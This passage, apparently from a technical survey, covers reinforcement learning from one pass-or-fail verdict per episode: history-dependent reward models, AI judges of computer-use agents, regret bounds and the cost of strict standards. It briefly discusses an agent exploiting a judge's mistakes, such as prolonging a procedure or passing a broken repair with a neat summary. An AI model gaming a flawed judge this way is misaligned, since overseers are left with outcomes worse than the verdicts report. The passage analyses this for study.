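The best-known attempt to model this is Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, to predict which of two clips of an agent's behavior a person would prefer. The model gives each clip the score

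w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_H r_H.

The reward r_h at step h can depend on everything up to that step, and the weight w_h can depend on the entire clip, including later steps. The higher one clip's score is relative to the other's, the higher the modeled probability that the person prefers it. If every weight is 1 and every reward depends only on the current state and action, this becomes the usual model with Markov step rewards.

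Kim and colleagues labeled the clips themselves, with 100 to 1,000 comparisons per task. They then used the learned rewards to train agents from recorded data and scored the agents on the original benchmarks.

| Tasks | Markov rewards | History-dependent rewards, equal weights | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking a four-legged robot through a maze | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Hopping and walking | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
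| Handling objects with a robot arm | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

The large gap in the maze doesn't settle whether the labelers were adding up Markov rewards. The model in the middle column also uses history, through a recurrent network that carries a hidden summary of earlier steps, but it gains little in the maze and does worse on the robot arm. The Preference Transformer also did well when a script produced the labels by adding up the benchmark's own Markov rewards. Kim and colleagues suggest that history lets the model learn a reward that is easier to train on. If so, part of its advantage doesn't come from how people judge. The agents were also trained only on the rewards r_h, without the weights.

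People often disagreed with the script, for instance because they noticed which way the robot was heading. This is evidence only against the benchmark's sum of step rewards, since a different step reward might have matched the people better. The most convincing case is a one-legged robot that learned double backflips from 300 human comparisons. Judging a double backflip requires counting rotations, and an agent trained with Markov rewards failed to learn it.

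### When AI systems judge agents

AI judges now assess many computer-use agents, which operate a phone or desktop by looking at the screen and tapping, clicking or typing. In *iOSWorld*, Jang, Woodside and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of judging phone agents. In one, a language model read the entire episode and gave a single pass or fail. It matched the human verdict on 89% of 128 episodes, with a κ of 0.77 (κ measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect). In the other, the model evaluated each screenshot independently. Jang and colleagues found this version more lenient but no better at telling good episodes from bad ones, so they used the whole-episode judge for their results.

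This result favors the holistic judge, but judging steps separately can work better or worse depending on how the judgments are combined. A rule that passes an episode as soon as one screenshot looks like a success is especially prone to false positives. If a judge wrongly sees success in 3% of screenshots, and the errors are independent, an episode with 20 screenshots, none showing success, has a 46% chance of passing. Averaging over the screenshots would reduce the effect of a single mistake.

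In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an AI judge for more detail. They split 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals, and human annotators labeled every step of an agent's attempt at each task. The judge read a whole episode in one request and labeled the same steps. The table shows its agreement with the annotators beside the corresponding figure for humans. The first four rows use macro-F1, which penalizes both missed and false labels. The last two rows use the share of subgoals judged correctly and 100 minus the average error in the task score, respectively.

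| What the judge has to determine | Best AI judge | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal a step is aimed at | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Whether that subgoal is feasible | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Whether the step makes progress | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Whether the step completes the subgoal | 94.3 | 97.6 |
| Whether the agent ever completed the subgoal | 94.1 | 95.6 |
| The task score, or share of subgoals completed | 93.0 | 96.0 |

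The AI judge is nearly as good as a human at recognizing what the agent completed, but much worse at deciding whether a step helped. Wang and colleagues point out that whether a step helped can be ambiguous. If a step adds a feature to a program but also introduces a bug, a judge can reasonably call it progress or not. The task score avoids this ambiguity, but it isn't a plain sum of step rewards, because each subgoal counts only once, even if several steps complete it.

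*SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that gives the whole episode seven scores, for qualities such as how much of the task the agent completed and how reliable the evidence of success is. A small statistical model turns these scores into a verdict. The judge classifies the individual steps separately, so the verdict isn't built from step labels. On 278 deliberately hard episodes, its verdicts reached an F1 of 74.2, compared with 82.2 for a human expert who judged the same episodes blind. Its F1 for finding the erroneous steps was 38.0. That figure isn't directly comparable with the F1 for verdicts, because only about a tenth of the steps were errors, which makes a high F1 harder to reach. Still, the accuracy of the judge's verdicts gives little reason to trust its account of where an agent went wrong.

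An AI judge's agreement with humans doesn't show whether it adds up the steps. If the humans apply an all-success standard, the AI judge agrees with them by not adding up the steps. Some errors also make a verdict more additive. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight" as a known bias, in which a judge overlooks faulty reasoning and considers only whether the final result is correct. That verdict is additive if the last state shows the result.

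### Is the judge biased, or is something missing from the state?

A judge may give a holistic verdict by mistake or for a good reason that the agent's state leaves out. The double backflip is a case of a good reason, because the number of rotations matters. Kahneman and colleagues regard the choice of the longer cold-water trial as a mistake. The students rated that trial as causing less discomfort overall, although it contained the whole short trial plus more discomfort.

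The difference matters because an agent that maximizes the verdict will exploit a mistake in it. Broome (1996) raises the question for doctors in *More pain or less?*, since they may be able to make a patient judge a procedure less bad by prolonging it with milder pain. An agent trained only on patients' verdicts would learn to prolong the procedure in this way.

Adding memory to the state can't separate the two explanations, because it can show what a judge is responding to but not whether the judge should be responding to it. Adding a count of rotations turns the backflip verdict into a sum of step rewards, and adding a record of the worst pain so far does the same for the peak-end rule.

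A more useful experiment changes something that can't justify a different verdict. Wan and colleagues did this with 123 episodes in which one screenshot was enough to show whether the agent had succeeded. They always gave that screenshot to a judge based on a small open model, then added others from the same episode. F1 fell from 68 to 61, mainly because the judge accepted more failed episodes. Adding meaningless images of the same size didn't lower F1, so input length wasn't the cause. *BabelJudge* (2026) uses a similar method to test for a preference for length, padding a correct episode with extra steps and checking whether the judge prefers the longer version.

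*BabelJudge* also tests a change that should affect the verdict. It corrupts the values an agent passes to a tool, and a good judge should then prefer the original, even if every other step is the same.

Asking human judges again in a different way can help show whether a holistic verdict is a mistake or has a sound reason behind it. If a preference reverses once the judge sees two episodes side by side, with the difference pointed out, it was probably a mistake. The dependence on wording that Scharbert and colleagues found is a similar warning sign. If careful judges still give the same holistic verdict with more time and information, a sound reason is more likely, though they could share a bias.

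An independent outcome, where one exists, is better evidence than a judge's verdict. Suppose a maintainer gives an agent no credit for three correct edits because the fourth is wrong. Running the program can confirm that it still prints the wrong dates. If the maintainer passes a broken repair because the agent finished with a neat summary, running the program will show that the repair is broken.

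## How can an agent learn from one yes-or-no verdict per episode?

A verdict on one episode helps an agent only if it is also evidence about other episodes. Chatterji and colleagues make that possible by assuming that a short description of an episode determines its chance of a pass. The description is a list of d numbers, the episode's features, written φ(τ). For a repair, one feature might be the number of edits. Another might be 1 if the agent wrote a test before its first edit and 0 otherwise. Each feature has a weight, and the weighted sum is the episode's latent score:

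w·φ(τ) = w₁φ₁(τ) + w₂φ₂(τ) + … + w_dφ_d(τ).

The logistic function turns the score into the probability of a pass:

P(pass | τ) = μ(w·φ(τ)), where μ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

A score of −2 gives a 12% chance of passing, 0 gives 50%, 2 gives 88% and 4 gives 98%. If writing the test first has a weight of 2, it raises the chance of passing to 88% for a repair that would otherwise have a 50% chance.

The agent can compute the features of any episode, but it has to learn the weights from the verdicts. It also has to learn how the environment responds to its actions. Chatterji and colleagues assume that the feature vector φ(τ) has length at most 1, which rescaling can ensure, and that the weight vector has length at most a known number B. Every score therefore lies between −B and B.

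The agent plays N episodes and tries to pass as many as it can. The value of a policy is its average pass probability, E[μ(w·φ(τ))]. Regret is the sum over episodes of how far the agent's policy falls short of the best history-dependent policy. If the best policy passes 90% of the time and the agent passes 70% of the time over 100 episodes, its regret is 20 passes. Efroni and colleagues studied noisy sums and left learning through a curve like μ as an open problem.

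### The features and the curve

In this model, either the features or the curve μ can make a verdict holistic. A feature can depend on the whole episode, for example by recording whether a test came before the first edit or whether all four edits were correct.

The curve matters even when every feature is a sum over steps. Suppose the first step of a two-step repair either adds 2 to the latent score or subtracts 2 from it, with equal probability. The agent sees the same screen in both cases. It can then stop, which leaves the score unchanged, or attempt a rewrite, which again adds or subtracts 2 with equal probability.

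| Score after the first step | Pass probability if the agent stops | Pass probability if it gambles on the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.881 | 0.741 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.259 |
| Average of the two | 0.500 | 0.500 |

From a score of 2, the rewrite leads to 4 or 0, and the average of μ(4) and μ(0) is (0.982 + 0.500)/2 = 0.741. From −2, it leads to 0 or −4, where the average is (0.500 + 0.018)/2 = 0.259.

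An agent that can't tell the two histories apart has to follow the same rule after both. It passes 50% of the time whether it always stops, always gambles, or flips a coin to decide. An agent that remembers the first step can stop at +2 and gamble at −2, which raises its pass rate to (0.881 + 0.259)/2 = 57%.

The average latent score is 0 under all of these policies, so the whole difference comes from the shape of the curve. Above 0 the curve flattens, so losing 2 points lowers its value more than gaining 2 points raises it. Below 0 the opposite is true. An agent should therefore avoid risk when its score is above 0 and take risks when it is below.

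An agent that learns only memoryless policies loses about 7 passes per 100 episodes here, however long it trains. Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* that, for a broader class of verdicts, a method that returns memoryless policies can have regret that grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

### Learning by optimism

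Chatterji and colleagues adapt UCBVI, an algorithm for ordinary reinforcement learning that gives the agent a bonus for trying actions whose results it is unsure about. Their version takes four steps before each episode.

**It estimates the weights.** The agent fits a logistic regression to all earlier episodes and verdicts. It looks for the weights that minimize

− Σ log(probability the weights gave to the verdict that arrived) + ½‖w‖².

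The last term penalizes large weights. Without it, a few early passes and no fails would push the estimates towards infinity.

**It works out how far off the predicted pass probabilities could be.** For an episode τ, the confidence width is

√κ · β · √(φ(τ)ᵀ M⁻¹ φ(τ)), where M = κI + Σ φφᵀ,

Here, I is the identity matrix, and the sum in M runs over the earlier episodes. The matrix M records which combinations of features the agent has seen. If there is a single feature and it equals 1 in all n earlier episodes, the last factor is 1/√(κ + n), so the width shrinks as verdicts accumulate. The width doesn't shrink for a combination of features the agent has never seen. The factor β grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes. With high probability, the true pass probability of every possible episode lies within this width of its estimate.

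The number κ (unrelated to the measure of agreement between judges) is one divided by the smallest slope of the curve μ over the allowed range of scores. Since 1/μ′(z) = exp(z) + 2 + exp(−z), κ is about 4 if all scores are near 0 and about 150 if they can reach 5. Chatterji and colleagues bound κ by exp(B), which is slightly too low (148 for B = 5), but the error doesn't change how their results scale. Where the curve is flat, even a large change in the weights hardly changes the pass rate, so a verdict carries little information about the weights.

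The agent estimates the dynamics by counting how often each action in each state led to each next state. It assigns a bonus of 4√(L/n), capped at 2, to each state-action pair it has tried n times. L contains the logarithm of the number of possible histories, because the value of reaching a state depends on how the agent got there. This logarithm grows only in proportion to the episode length H, which keeps the final bound manageable.

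**The agent plans optimistically.** It adds the confidence width to each possible episode's estimated pass probability, caps the result at 1, then adds the bonuses for uncertain dynamics. It picks the history-dependent policy with the highest expected total under its estimated dynamics.

Optimism works because the inflated value of the chosen policy is, with high probability, at least the true value of the best policy. The agent's shortfall in an episode is therefore no larger than the inflation. If the policy falls short, it does so on episodes the agent was unsure about, and the new data reduce that uncertainty.

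With S states and A actions, the regret is at most of order

[H√((H + S)SA) + H² + √(κd)(d³ + B^(3/2))] · √N,

leaving out logarithms and a term that doesn't grow with √N. The part with H, S and A is the price of learning the dynamics. The part with κ, d and B is the price of learning from verdicts, and it follows from the confidence widths. The squares of their last factors add up to at most about 2d·log N over all episodes, so the factors themselves add up to at most about √(2dN·log N). Multiplying by √κ and by β, which is of order d³ + B^(3/2), gives the result.

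A regret of order √N means that the average shortfall per episode falls towards zero. With 100 times as many episodes, the bound on this average is a tenth as large. But with only four features and B = 5, the part of the regret bound that comes from learning from verdicts is about 1,800√N, even without the constants and logarithms. That is more than N, the largest regret possible, so the bound is uninformative until the agent has played over 3 million episodes. An agent may well learn much faster than the bound implies, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a few hundred verdicts from a maintainer are enough.

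The choice of features can matter even more. Suppose a repair should pass 99% of the time if all four edits are correct and at most 1% of the time otherwise. One feature that is 1 for a perfect repair and −1 for any other achieves this with a weight of 4.6, and κ is about 100. If the designer instead supplies only a constant and the number of correct edits, n, the score has to be about 9.2 × (n − 3.5) to separate three correct edits from four as sharply. A repair with no correct edits then scores −32, and κ is about 10¹⁴. Both descriptions fit the all-success standard well, but the guarantee is worthless for the second. κ grows this large because the curve has to imitate a sharp threshold, which the designer can avoid by supplying a feature that already contains the threshold, provided they know to include it.

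### Planning with a running score

The optimistic planning step may be too slow to compute, because the planner may need a separate decision for every history if features can depend on anything in the episode. Chatterji and colleagues therefore give a second algorithm that learns more slowly but is feasible to compute. It needs two more assumptions.

One assumption is that the features add up over steps, so that φ(τ) = φ₁(s₁, a₁) + … + φ_H(s_H, a_H). The agent can then summarize its history by the score so far. This assumption excludes features such as "a test came before the first edit", unless the state already records whether the agent has written a test. The efficient algorithm therefore handles verdicts that are holistic only because of the curve, and the slow algorithm is still needed when the features don't add up over steps.

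The other assumption is explorability. Features from different steps must be at right angles, and for every direction in the feature space, some policy must reach an average of at least ω > 0 in that direction. This rules out any combination of weights that affects only episodes the agent can't bring about.

The algorithm also replaces the whole-episode width with a sum of single-step widths, which a planner can add up as it goes. The sum is never smaller than the whole-episode width, so the agent stays optimistic, but it can be much larger if the agent has rarely seen some directions. To prevent this, the agent first builds a mixture of exploratory policies. It repeatedly finds the direction it has covered least and trains an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm to go as far as possible in that direction. Later, it uses this mixture in episode t with probability 1/t^(1/3), which is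 10% at episode 1,000 and 1% at episode 1,000,000.

The exploration is costly. Over a million episodes, the agent spends about 15,000 on it, whereas √N is only 1,000. The leading term of the regret becomes

(√(κH) · d/ω)(d³ + B^(3/2)) · N^(2/3).

The planner then works backwards through a table, as in the Bellman recursion, but with the running score as part of the state. In the stop-or-gamble example, the table for the last step has one entry for a score of +2 (stop, 0.881) and one for −2 (gamble, 0.259). The value at the start is their average, 0.570. In general the score can take too many values to list, so the planner divides the score's range into narrow intervals and treats all scores in an interval as equal. The slope of μ is at most 1/4, so a rounding error of 0.04 in the score changes the pass probability by at most 0.01.

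The agent needs three running totals while it is still learning: the estimated score, the confidence widths and the bonuses for uncertain dynamics. Chatterji and colleagues divide the range of each total into intervals of width ε/(6H²) to get within ε of the best optimistic value. If the totals range from −ζ to ζ, each needs 12H²ζ/ε intervals. Time and memory grow only polynomially, but the amounts needed are still large. For a four-step repair with ζ = 5 and ε = 0.1, there are 9,600 intervals per total and nearly 900 billion combinations for each state at each step. An agent that already knew the weights and the dynamics would need only the running score, with its 9,600 intervals.

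The same technique handles the attitudes to risk discussed earlier. *Risk-sensitive Semi-Markov Decision Problems with Discounted Cost and General Utilities* (2021) puts the accumulated cost in the state, sets the cost of each step to zero, and applies the utility function once at the end. *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that, for a broad family of such goals, some optimal policy depends only on the current state and the reward collected so far. It also rounds rewards to a grid. An agent in those problems observes its running total, but an agent that gets one verdict per episode has to estimate the total from weights it is still learning, so its estimate may put it ahead when it is behind.

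### Should the agent maximize passes or the latent score?

*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* assumes verdicts from the same logistic curve but gives the agent a different goal. The agent estimates the latent score from the passes and fails, then maximizes the average score, E[w·φ(τ)]. The latent score is a sum of Markov step rewards, so the best policy needs no memory.

The two goals can favor different actions, as they did with the cautious edit and the bold rewrite. Suppose one option always gives a score of 1, and the other gives 4 or −1 with equal probability.

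| Option | Average latent score | Pass probability |
|---|---|---|
| A certain 1 | 1.0 | 73% |
| 4 or −1, with equal probability | 1.5 | 63% |

An agent that maximizes the score takes the gamble every time. It has no regret in terms of score, but it gives up about 106 passes per 1,000 episodes. An agent that maximizes passes takes the certain option and gives up half a point per episode. The regret bounds for the two goals can't be compared directly because one measures lost points and the other measures lost passes.

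Maximizing the score makes learning much easier. The SegBiTS algorithm fits a logistic regression, then adds random noise to the estimated weights, with more noise where it has less data. It treats the noisy weights as step rewards and plans with the ordinary Bellman recursion. The noise makes the agent try different plausible weights, so it explores without a separate bonus for each episode. SegBiTS is efficient to compute and has regret of order √N. Neither of Chatterji and colleagues' algorithms achieves both for passes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, extend the approach to very large state spaces. They also maximize the score, which they say allows them to consider only memoryless policies and design efficient algorithms.

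That is a good reason to prefer the goal mathematically, but it doesn't show that the overseer wants it. Maximizing the score is right if the score measures something whose amount matters and the verdict only roughly indicates that amount. Suppose passengers rate each self-driving car ride thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the company wants to minimize total discomfort across all rides. A very smooth ride can then make up for a slightly rough one, even if both would get a thumbs-up. If the consequences depend on the verdict itself, it is right to maximize passes instead. For example, a maintainer either merges a repair or doesn't, and a repair that passes by a wide margin fixes no more dates than one that barely passes.

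Another reason for caution about the score is that nobody observes it and its scale comes from the assumed curve. Under the logistic curve, the score is the logarithm of the odds of a pass. Going from 0 to 2 raises the pass probability from 50% to 88%, while going from 4 to 6 raises it only from 98.2% to 99.8%, yet both count as a gain of 2 points. If the same pass rates had come from a straight line instead, the score would rise in proportion to the pass probability, and the certain option in the table would have the higher average score. An agent that maximizes the score would then switch to the certain option, even though the verdicts were the same, while an agent that maximizes passes would not change its choice. Someone who chooses the score as the goal therefore needs a reason, independent of the verdicts, to think that equal steps in the score are equally valuable.

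Maximizing the score and maximizing the pass probability favor the same behavior if the agent fully controls the outcome, because the curve relating them always rises, as with the logarithms earlier. The two goals also nearly agree if all scores are close to 0. Between −1 and 1, the curve stays within 0.01 of a straight line, so an agent that maximizes the score loses less than 2 percentage points of pass probability. The goals diverge when outcomes are uncertain and some episodes are almost sure to pass or fail.

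### Dropping the logistic curve and the known features

Later work relaxes both of the main assumptions in Chatterji and colleagues' model. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop*, mostly study comparisons between episodes, but they also treat the case of one yes-or-no verdict per episode. They let the pass probability be any function g(τ), as long as it belongs to a class of functions that the agent knows in advance. The agent fits g by least squares and plans optimistically over all functions in the class that still fit the data. The part of the regret that comes from the verdicts is of order

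√(d_G · log 𝒩 · N).

The covering number 𝒩 is the number of functions needed to approximate every function in the class. The eluder dimension d_G is, roughly, the length of the longest sequence of episodes in which no episode's pass probability can be predicted from the earlier ones. If the class contains every possible function, such a sequence can include every episode, and the bound is useless. The agent still needs some assumption about how episodes resemble each other, but that assumption no longer has to be a list of features and a logistic curve.

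The flat parts of the curve are still a problem in this more general theory. For a logistic verdict with d features, Chen and colleagues bound the eluder dimension by about d times the square of the ratio of the steepest slope to the flattest. With scores up to 5, that ratio is about 38, so the regret from verdicts is of order 38d√N, or about 150√N with four features. This is much lower than the 1,800√N above because regret grows more slowly with d, although it depends more strongly on flatness. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is computationally inefficient because the feedback is non-Markovian.

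They also show how to turn verdicts into comparisons, so that a method designed for comparisons can use them. The agent runs two episodes and prefers the one that passed, flipping a coin if both passed or both failed. If the episodes pass with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the agent prefers the first with probability (1 + p₁ − p₂)/2, which is 65% when p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 0.6.

Kausik and colleagues start from the judge instead. A person who reads a long text may become confused, amused or annoyed along the way, and these internal states affect the final verdict although the agent never sees them. In the version that they can solve, the history determines the internal state through an unknown function from a known class. Their algorithm learns the environment's dynamics separately from the judge's response. This avoids treating every history as a new state, which would make the cost of learning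 the dynamics exponential in H. For one verdict per episode, the regret is of order

(S√(HA) + √(d_E · d_C)) · √N,

where d_E is again an eluder dimension and d_C is the logarithm of a covering number.

They state that both quantities equal d in Chatterji and colleagues' setting, which would reduce the bound for learning from verdicts to d√N. That comparison seems too favorable. It is correct for a score that is linear in the features, but by Chen and colleagues' calculation, a pass probability that goes through the logistic curve can have a larger eluder dimension. The dependence on d and H does improve, but a flat curve probably still makes learning harder.

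In Ren and Xie's approach, by contrast, the agent knows the aggregation rule σ that combines step quantities into a verdict, but not the quantities themselves, such as whether each edit was correct. It looks for step quantities that reproduce the recorded verdicts when σ combines them, and plans with a Bellman recursion suited to σ. This works only if σ meets the condition on averaging given earlier, which a logistic curve applied to a sum does not.

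Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, don't need a known curve, but they use comparisons instead of single verdicts. An episode's worth can be any function of the whole episode, and the judge only has to be more likely to prefer the better option as the difference in worth increases. The agent slightly changes its policy at random, runs a batch of episodes with each of the old and new policies, and asks the judge which batch is better. After several such comparisons, the agent moves towards the new policy if the majority favored it and away otherwise.

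Zhang and Ying use batches because comparing single episodes can mislead. Suppose one policy always produces an episode worth 1, while another produces one worth 10 with probability 0.4 and one worth 0 otherwise. The second policy's episodes are worth 4 on average, but a judge who always recognizes the better episode prefers the first policy's episode 60% of the time. Averages over large batches reveal the true difference, although Zhang and Ying concede that people may not be able to judge large batches accurately.

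Their guarantee is also weaker than a regret bound, because the agent approaches a policy that small changes can't improve, which may not be the best one. The policies in their analysis depend only on the current state and the step number. In the stop-or-gamble example, every such policy passes 50% of the time, so no small change helps and the agent can't learn to do better. To reach 57%, the state would have to include the result of the first step.

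## How many verdicts does learning take, and when is the number hopeless?

A pass/fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, which it reaches only when passes and fails are equally likely. If 99.3% of episodes pass, the average verdict carries about 0.06 bits. If one in a million passes, it carries about 0.00002 bits. An agent therefore needs far more verdicts to learn when nearly all of them are the same. This uniformity can arise because the agent's episodes lie on a flat part of the curve μ (saturation), or because the standard is so strict that almost no episode meets it.

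### Saturation

The regret bound of Chatterji and colleagues grows with κ, the largest value of 1/μ′(z) over the possible scores z, where μ′ is the slope of the curve. If scores can reach 5, κ is about 150.

Suppose an agent repeats the same episode n times and estimates the episode's score z from the share of passes. The standard error of that share is √(μ(z)(1 − μ(z))/n), which equals √(μ′(z)/n). Dividing by the slope μ′(z) gives the standard error of the score, 1/√(n·μ′(z)). Reducing this error to 0.1 takes 400 verdicts at a score of 0 and about 15,000 at a score of 5.

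At the top of the curve, the harm from saturation depends on the agent's goal. Near a score of 5, an error of 0.1 in the score changes the pass probability by less than 0.1 percentage points, so an agent whose only goal is to pass loses almost nothing. Saturation does more harm if the goal is to maximize the latent score, or if the agent uses what it learned from easy episodes to predict hard ones. At the bottom of the curve, saturation hurts every agent, because almost every episode fails and there is a lot of room to improve.

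*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* measures the cost for an agent whose goal is the latent score, which is a sum of step rewards. An overseer divides each episode into m equal segments and gives a yes-or-no verdict on each. If step rewards are at most r in size, each segment's score lies between −Hr/m and Hr/m. The regret bound for the SegBiTS algorithm then contains the factor exp(Hr/(2m)), which is roughly the square root of κ for a single segment. For Hr = 20, the values are:

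| Segments judged per episode | Highest possible score of a segment | κ | Factor in the regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | about 485 million | about 22,000 |
| 2 | 10 | about 22,000 | 148 |
| 5 | 4 | 57 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 2 | 9.5 | 2.7 |

No algorithm can avoid a factor of nearly this size in the worst case. For any c between 0 and 1/2, there are environments where the regret is at least of order exp((1/2 − c)Hr/m) · √(SAmN). This lower bound applies only when the number of episodes N exceeds the order of exp(Hr/m), which is hundreds of millions of episodes for Hr = 20 and a single verdict.

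The proof uses an environment in which the best action earns r at every step and the others earn very slightly less. Every episode then scores close to Hr, and almost every episode passes whatever the agent does. The agent's regret in points is large, but it loses almost no passes. The lower bound therefore matters if the goal is a high latent score, but it doesn't show that an agent trying to collect passes would do badly.

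If the overseer reports each segment's total instead of a yes or no, the number of segments hardly matters. More segments give the agent more numbers, but each number covers less of the episode, and the two effects roughly cancel.

The experiments used episodes of 100 steps with r = 0.5. States were good (a reward of 0.5) or bad (−0.5). The best of five actions led to a good state 90% of the time, and the other four did so 10% of the time. Regret over 30,000 episodes, averaged across 20 runs, fell rapidly as the number of segments increased. In a smaller environment where the agent saw totals, regret changed little with the number of segments.

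The environment explains the size of the effect. An agent that picks actions at random has an average latent score of about −24, so with one verdict per episode it would pass fewer than three episodes in a million. With twenty segments, it would pass about 27% of the segments.

Dividing an episode into segments helps only if the overseer can judge each segment separately. A maintainer who sees only the second half of a repair can't tell whether a test came before the first edit.

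### Rarity

A strict standard can make learning hopeless even when the verdicts have no noise and no curve that flattens out. Ren and Xie prove this for the all-success verdict with a simple environment. At each of H steps, the agent chooses between two actions, one of which is correct. The state contains only the step number, and an episode passes only if all H actions are correct. The agent can't experiment and has to learn from n recorded episodes in which a coin flip determined every action.

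Each action appears at each step in about half of the episodes, so no action is more than twice as common under the best policy as in the data. The data are therefore good by a common measure, even though any complete sequence of actions, including the correct one, has a probability of only 2^(−H).

The proof has three steps:

1. Any policy the agent learns contains a guess at the correct sequence, namely the policy's most likely action at each step. If the guess is wrong anywhere, the policy takes the correct action there at most half the time, so it passes at most half the time. The best policy always passes, so the shortfall is at least 1/2.
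2. Consider two possible correct sequences. They lead to different verdicts only on episodes that match one of them exactly. The chance that n random episodes include such a match is at most n · 2 · 2^(−H), or n · 2^(1−H).
3. Without a match, the agent's data are identical in both cases, and no guess can be right for both. If each sequence is equally likely to be the correct one, the agent guesses wrong at least half the time.

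For at least one of the two sequences, the expected shortfall is therefore at least

½ · ½ · (1 − n · 2^(1−H)).

Guaranteeing a shortfall below 1/8 takes more than 2^(H−2) episodes, or more than 262,144 when H = 20.

The true number is higher, because the proof compares only two sequences when there are about a million. After 262,144 random episodes, there is a 78% chance that none has passed, which would leave more than 800,000 possible sequences. The first pass takes 1,048,576 episodes on average, but it reveals the whole correct sequence. Counting bits gives a similar figure. The correct sequence is 20 yes-or-no choices, or 20 bits, so at 0.00002 bits per verdict the agent needs about 980,000 verdicts.

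Letting the agent choose its own episodes barely helps. Each fail verdict rules out only one sequence, so an agent that never repeats a sequence still needs about 524,000 attempts on average.

The same choices are much easier to learn if the verdict is a noisy sum. Ren and Xie prove their lower bound for sums in an environment that also has two actions per step and two possible labels, so coarse labels don't explain why the all-success standard is so hard. A correct action there earns slightly more than a wrong one, and the label is H with probability equal to the total reward divided by H, and 0 otherwise. Each correct action raises the chance of the high label by the same amount, whatever happens at the other steps, so every episode gives evidence about every step.

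With good coverage of single steps, it takes on the order of H⁴/ε² episodes to come within ε of the best total. When the agent sees every step reward, the lower bound is on the order of H³/ε². If the acceptable shortfall ε is an eighth of the maximum total, H⁴/ε² equals 64H². Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 25,600 episodes for 20 steps and 102,400 for 40. For the same increase in steps, the all-success bound rises from 262,144 to about 275 billion.

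*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) and *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also assume that an episode's total is a sum of step rewards. Even under that assumption, the second paper gives a setting in which learning from totals alone takes exponentially many episodes.

### Rules that can stay learnable

Ren and Xie also describe a class of aggregation rules for which learning from recorded episodes can be feasible. These rules meet the condition on averaging given earlier, which requires them to be affine in v, the value of everything that comes later. If u is the quantity at the current step, the rule has the form

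a(u) · v + b(u),

where a(u) must also lie between 0 and 1 and neither a nor b may change abruptly. For a sum, a is 1 and b is u. For the all-success verdict, a is u and b is 0.

Their algorithm for this class, generalized OPAC, fits step quantities to the recorded verdicts, as described earlier, but pessimistically. Among the quantities and values that fit well, it favors those that make the current policy look worst compared with the recorded actions. It then shifts the policy towards actions that still look good under these estimates. After many rounds, it picks one of the resulting policies at random and follows it for a whole episode. Pessimism is needed because an agent with a fixed dataset can't test its guesses, as an optimistic agent that experiments can, and so must avoid actions that look good only because the data contain little evidence about them.

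Two coefficients determine how many episodes the algorithm needs, and its guarantee requires more episodes in proportion to each:

- κ(σ), which is not the κ of the logistic curve, measures how well verdicts can hide differences between steps. It compares two candidate sets of step quantities and asks how much they differ step by step, relative to how much the resulting verdicts differ on the recorded episodes. The coefficient is the largest such ratio.
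- χ(σ) makes the same comparison for planning. It is large if different step quantities can lead to nearly the same values in the Bellman recursion.

The all-success verdict has the right form, but its coefficients can be very large. In the 20-step example, two candidate sequences can differ at all 20 steps, yet their verdicts differ on only 2 of the 1,048,576 possible episodes. κ(σ) is therefore at least 20 × 524,288, or about 10 million. χ(σ) depends on the chance that all the remaining steps succeed. If that chance is never below 1/2, χ(σ) is at most 4, but if it can fall to 1 in 1,000, the upper limit on χ(σ) is a million.

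A verdict can also hide a failure. Suppose an overseer adds up the points for each step and stops after the first step that scores zero or less. Ten steps worth 0.1 each total 1, and so does an episode that scores 1, 1 and then −1, although the first agent made steady progress and the second failed at the third step. Ren and Xie's guarantee doesn't cover this rule because the rule stops counting so abruptly, but it can cover a smoothed version.

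### What would make learning feasible?

Both coefficients depend on the recorded episodes as well as the rule, and coin flips are about the worst source of episodes for an all-success standard. Suppose instead that the episodes come from a person or an agent who already chooses correctly most of the time, with independent mistakes. For 20 steps:

| Chance of a correct action at each step | Episodes that pass | Average number of episodes until the first pass |
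|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% | 1,048,576 |
| 80% | 1.2% | 87 |
| 90% | 12% | 8 |
| 95% | 36% | 3 |

Between the first row and the last, coverage of single steps hardly changes, but the frequency of complete successful episodes in the data does. The best policy takes each correct action twice as often as the data do in the first row and 1.05 times as often in the last. A few demonstrations that pass can therefore be more useful than a million random attempts. An overseer can check the pass rate before training. If none of 300 episodes passes, the rate is probably below 1%, although this doesn't show whether it is 1 in 500 or 1 in a million.

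Real agents may do worse than the table suggests, because their mistakes aren't independent. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) linked simple math problems so that each answer fed into the next problem. A small language model solved 83% of single problems but only 20% of three-problem chains. If its mistakes were independent, it would have solved about 57% of the chains.

They then trained the model on chains of one problem, then two, and so on up to five, scoring only the final answer. Accuracy on five-problem chains rose from 3.57% to 9.82%, so the trained model still failed about nine in ten of them. Training only on five-problem chains, only on single problems, or on a random mixture of lengths did not improve accuracy on long chains. The curriculum works because each stage makes passes more common at the next. Training on chains of up to three problems raised accuracy on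 four-problem chains from 6.70% to 15.55%. Motwani and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, a curriculum needs exponentially fewer samples than training on full-length chains.

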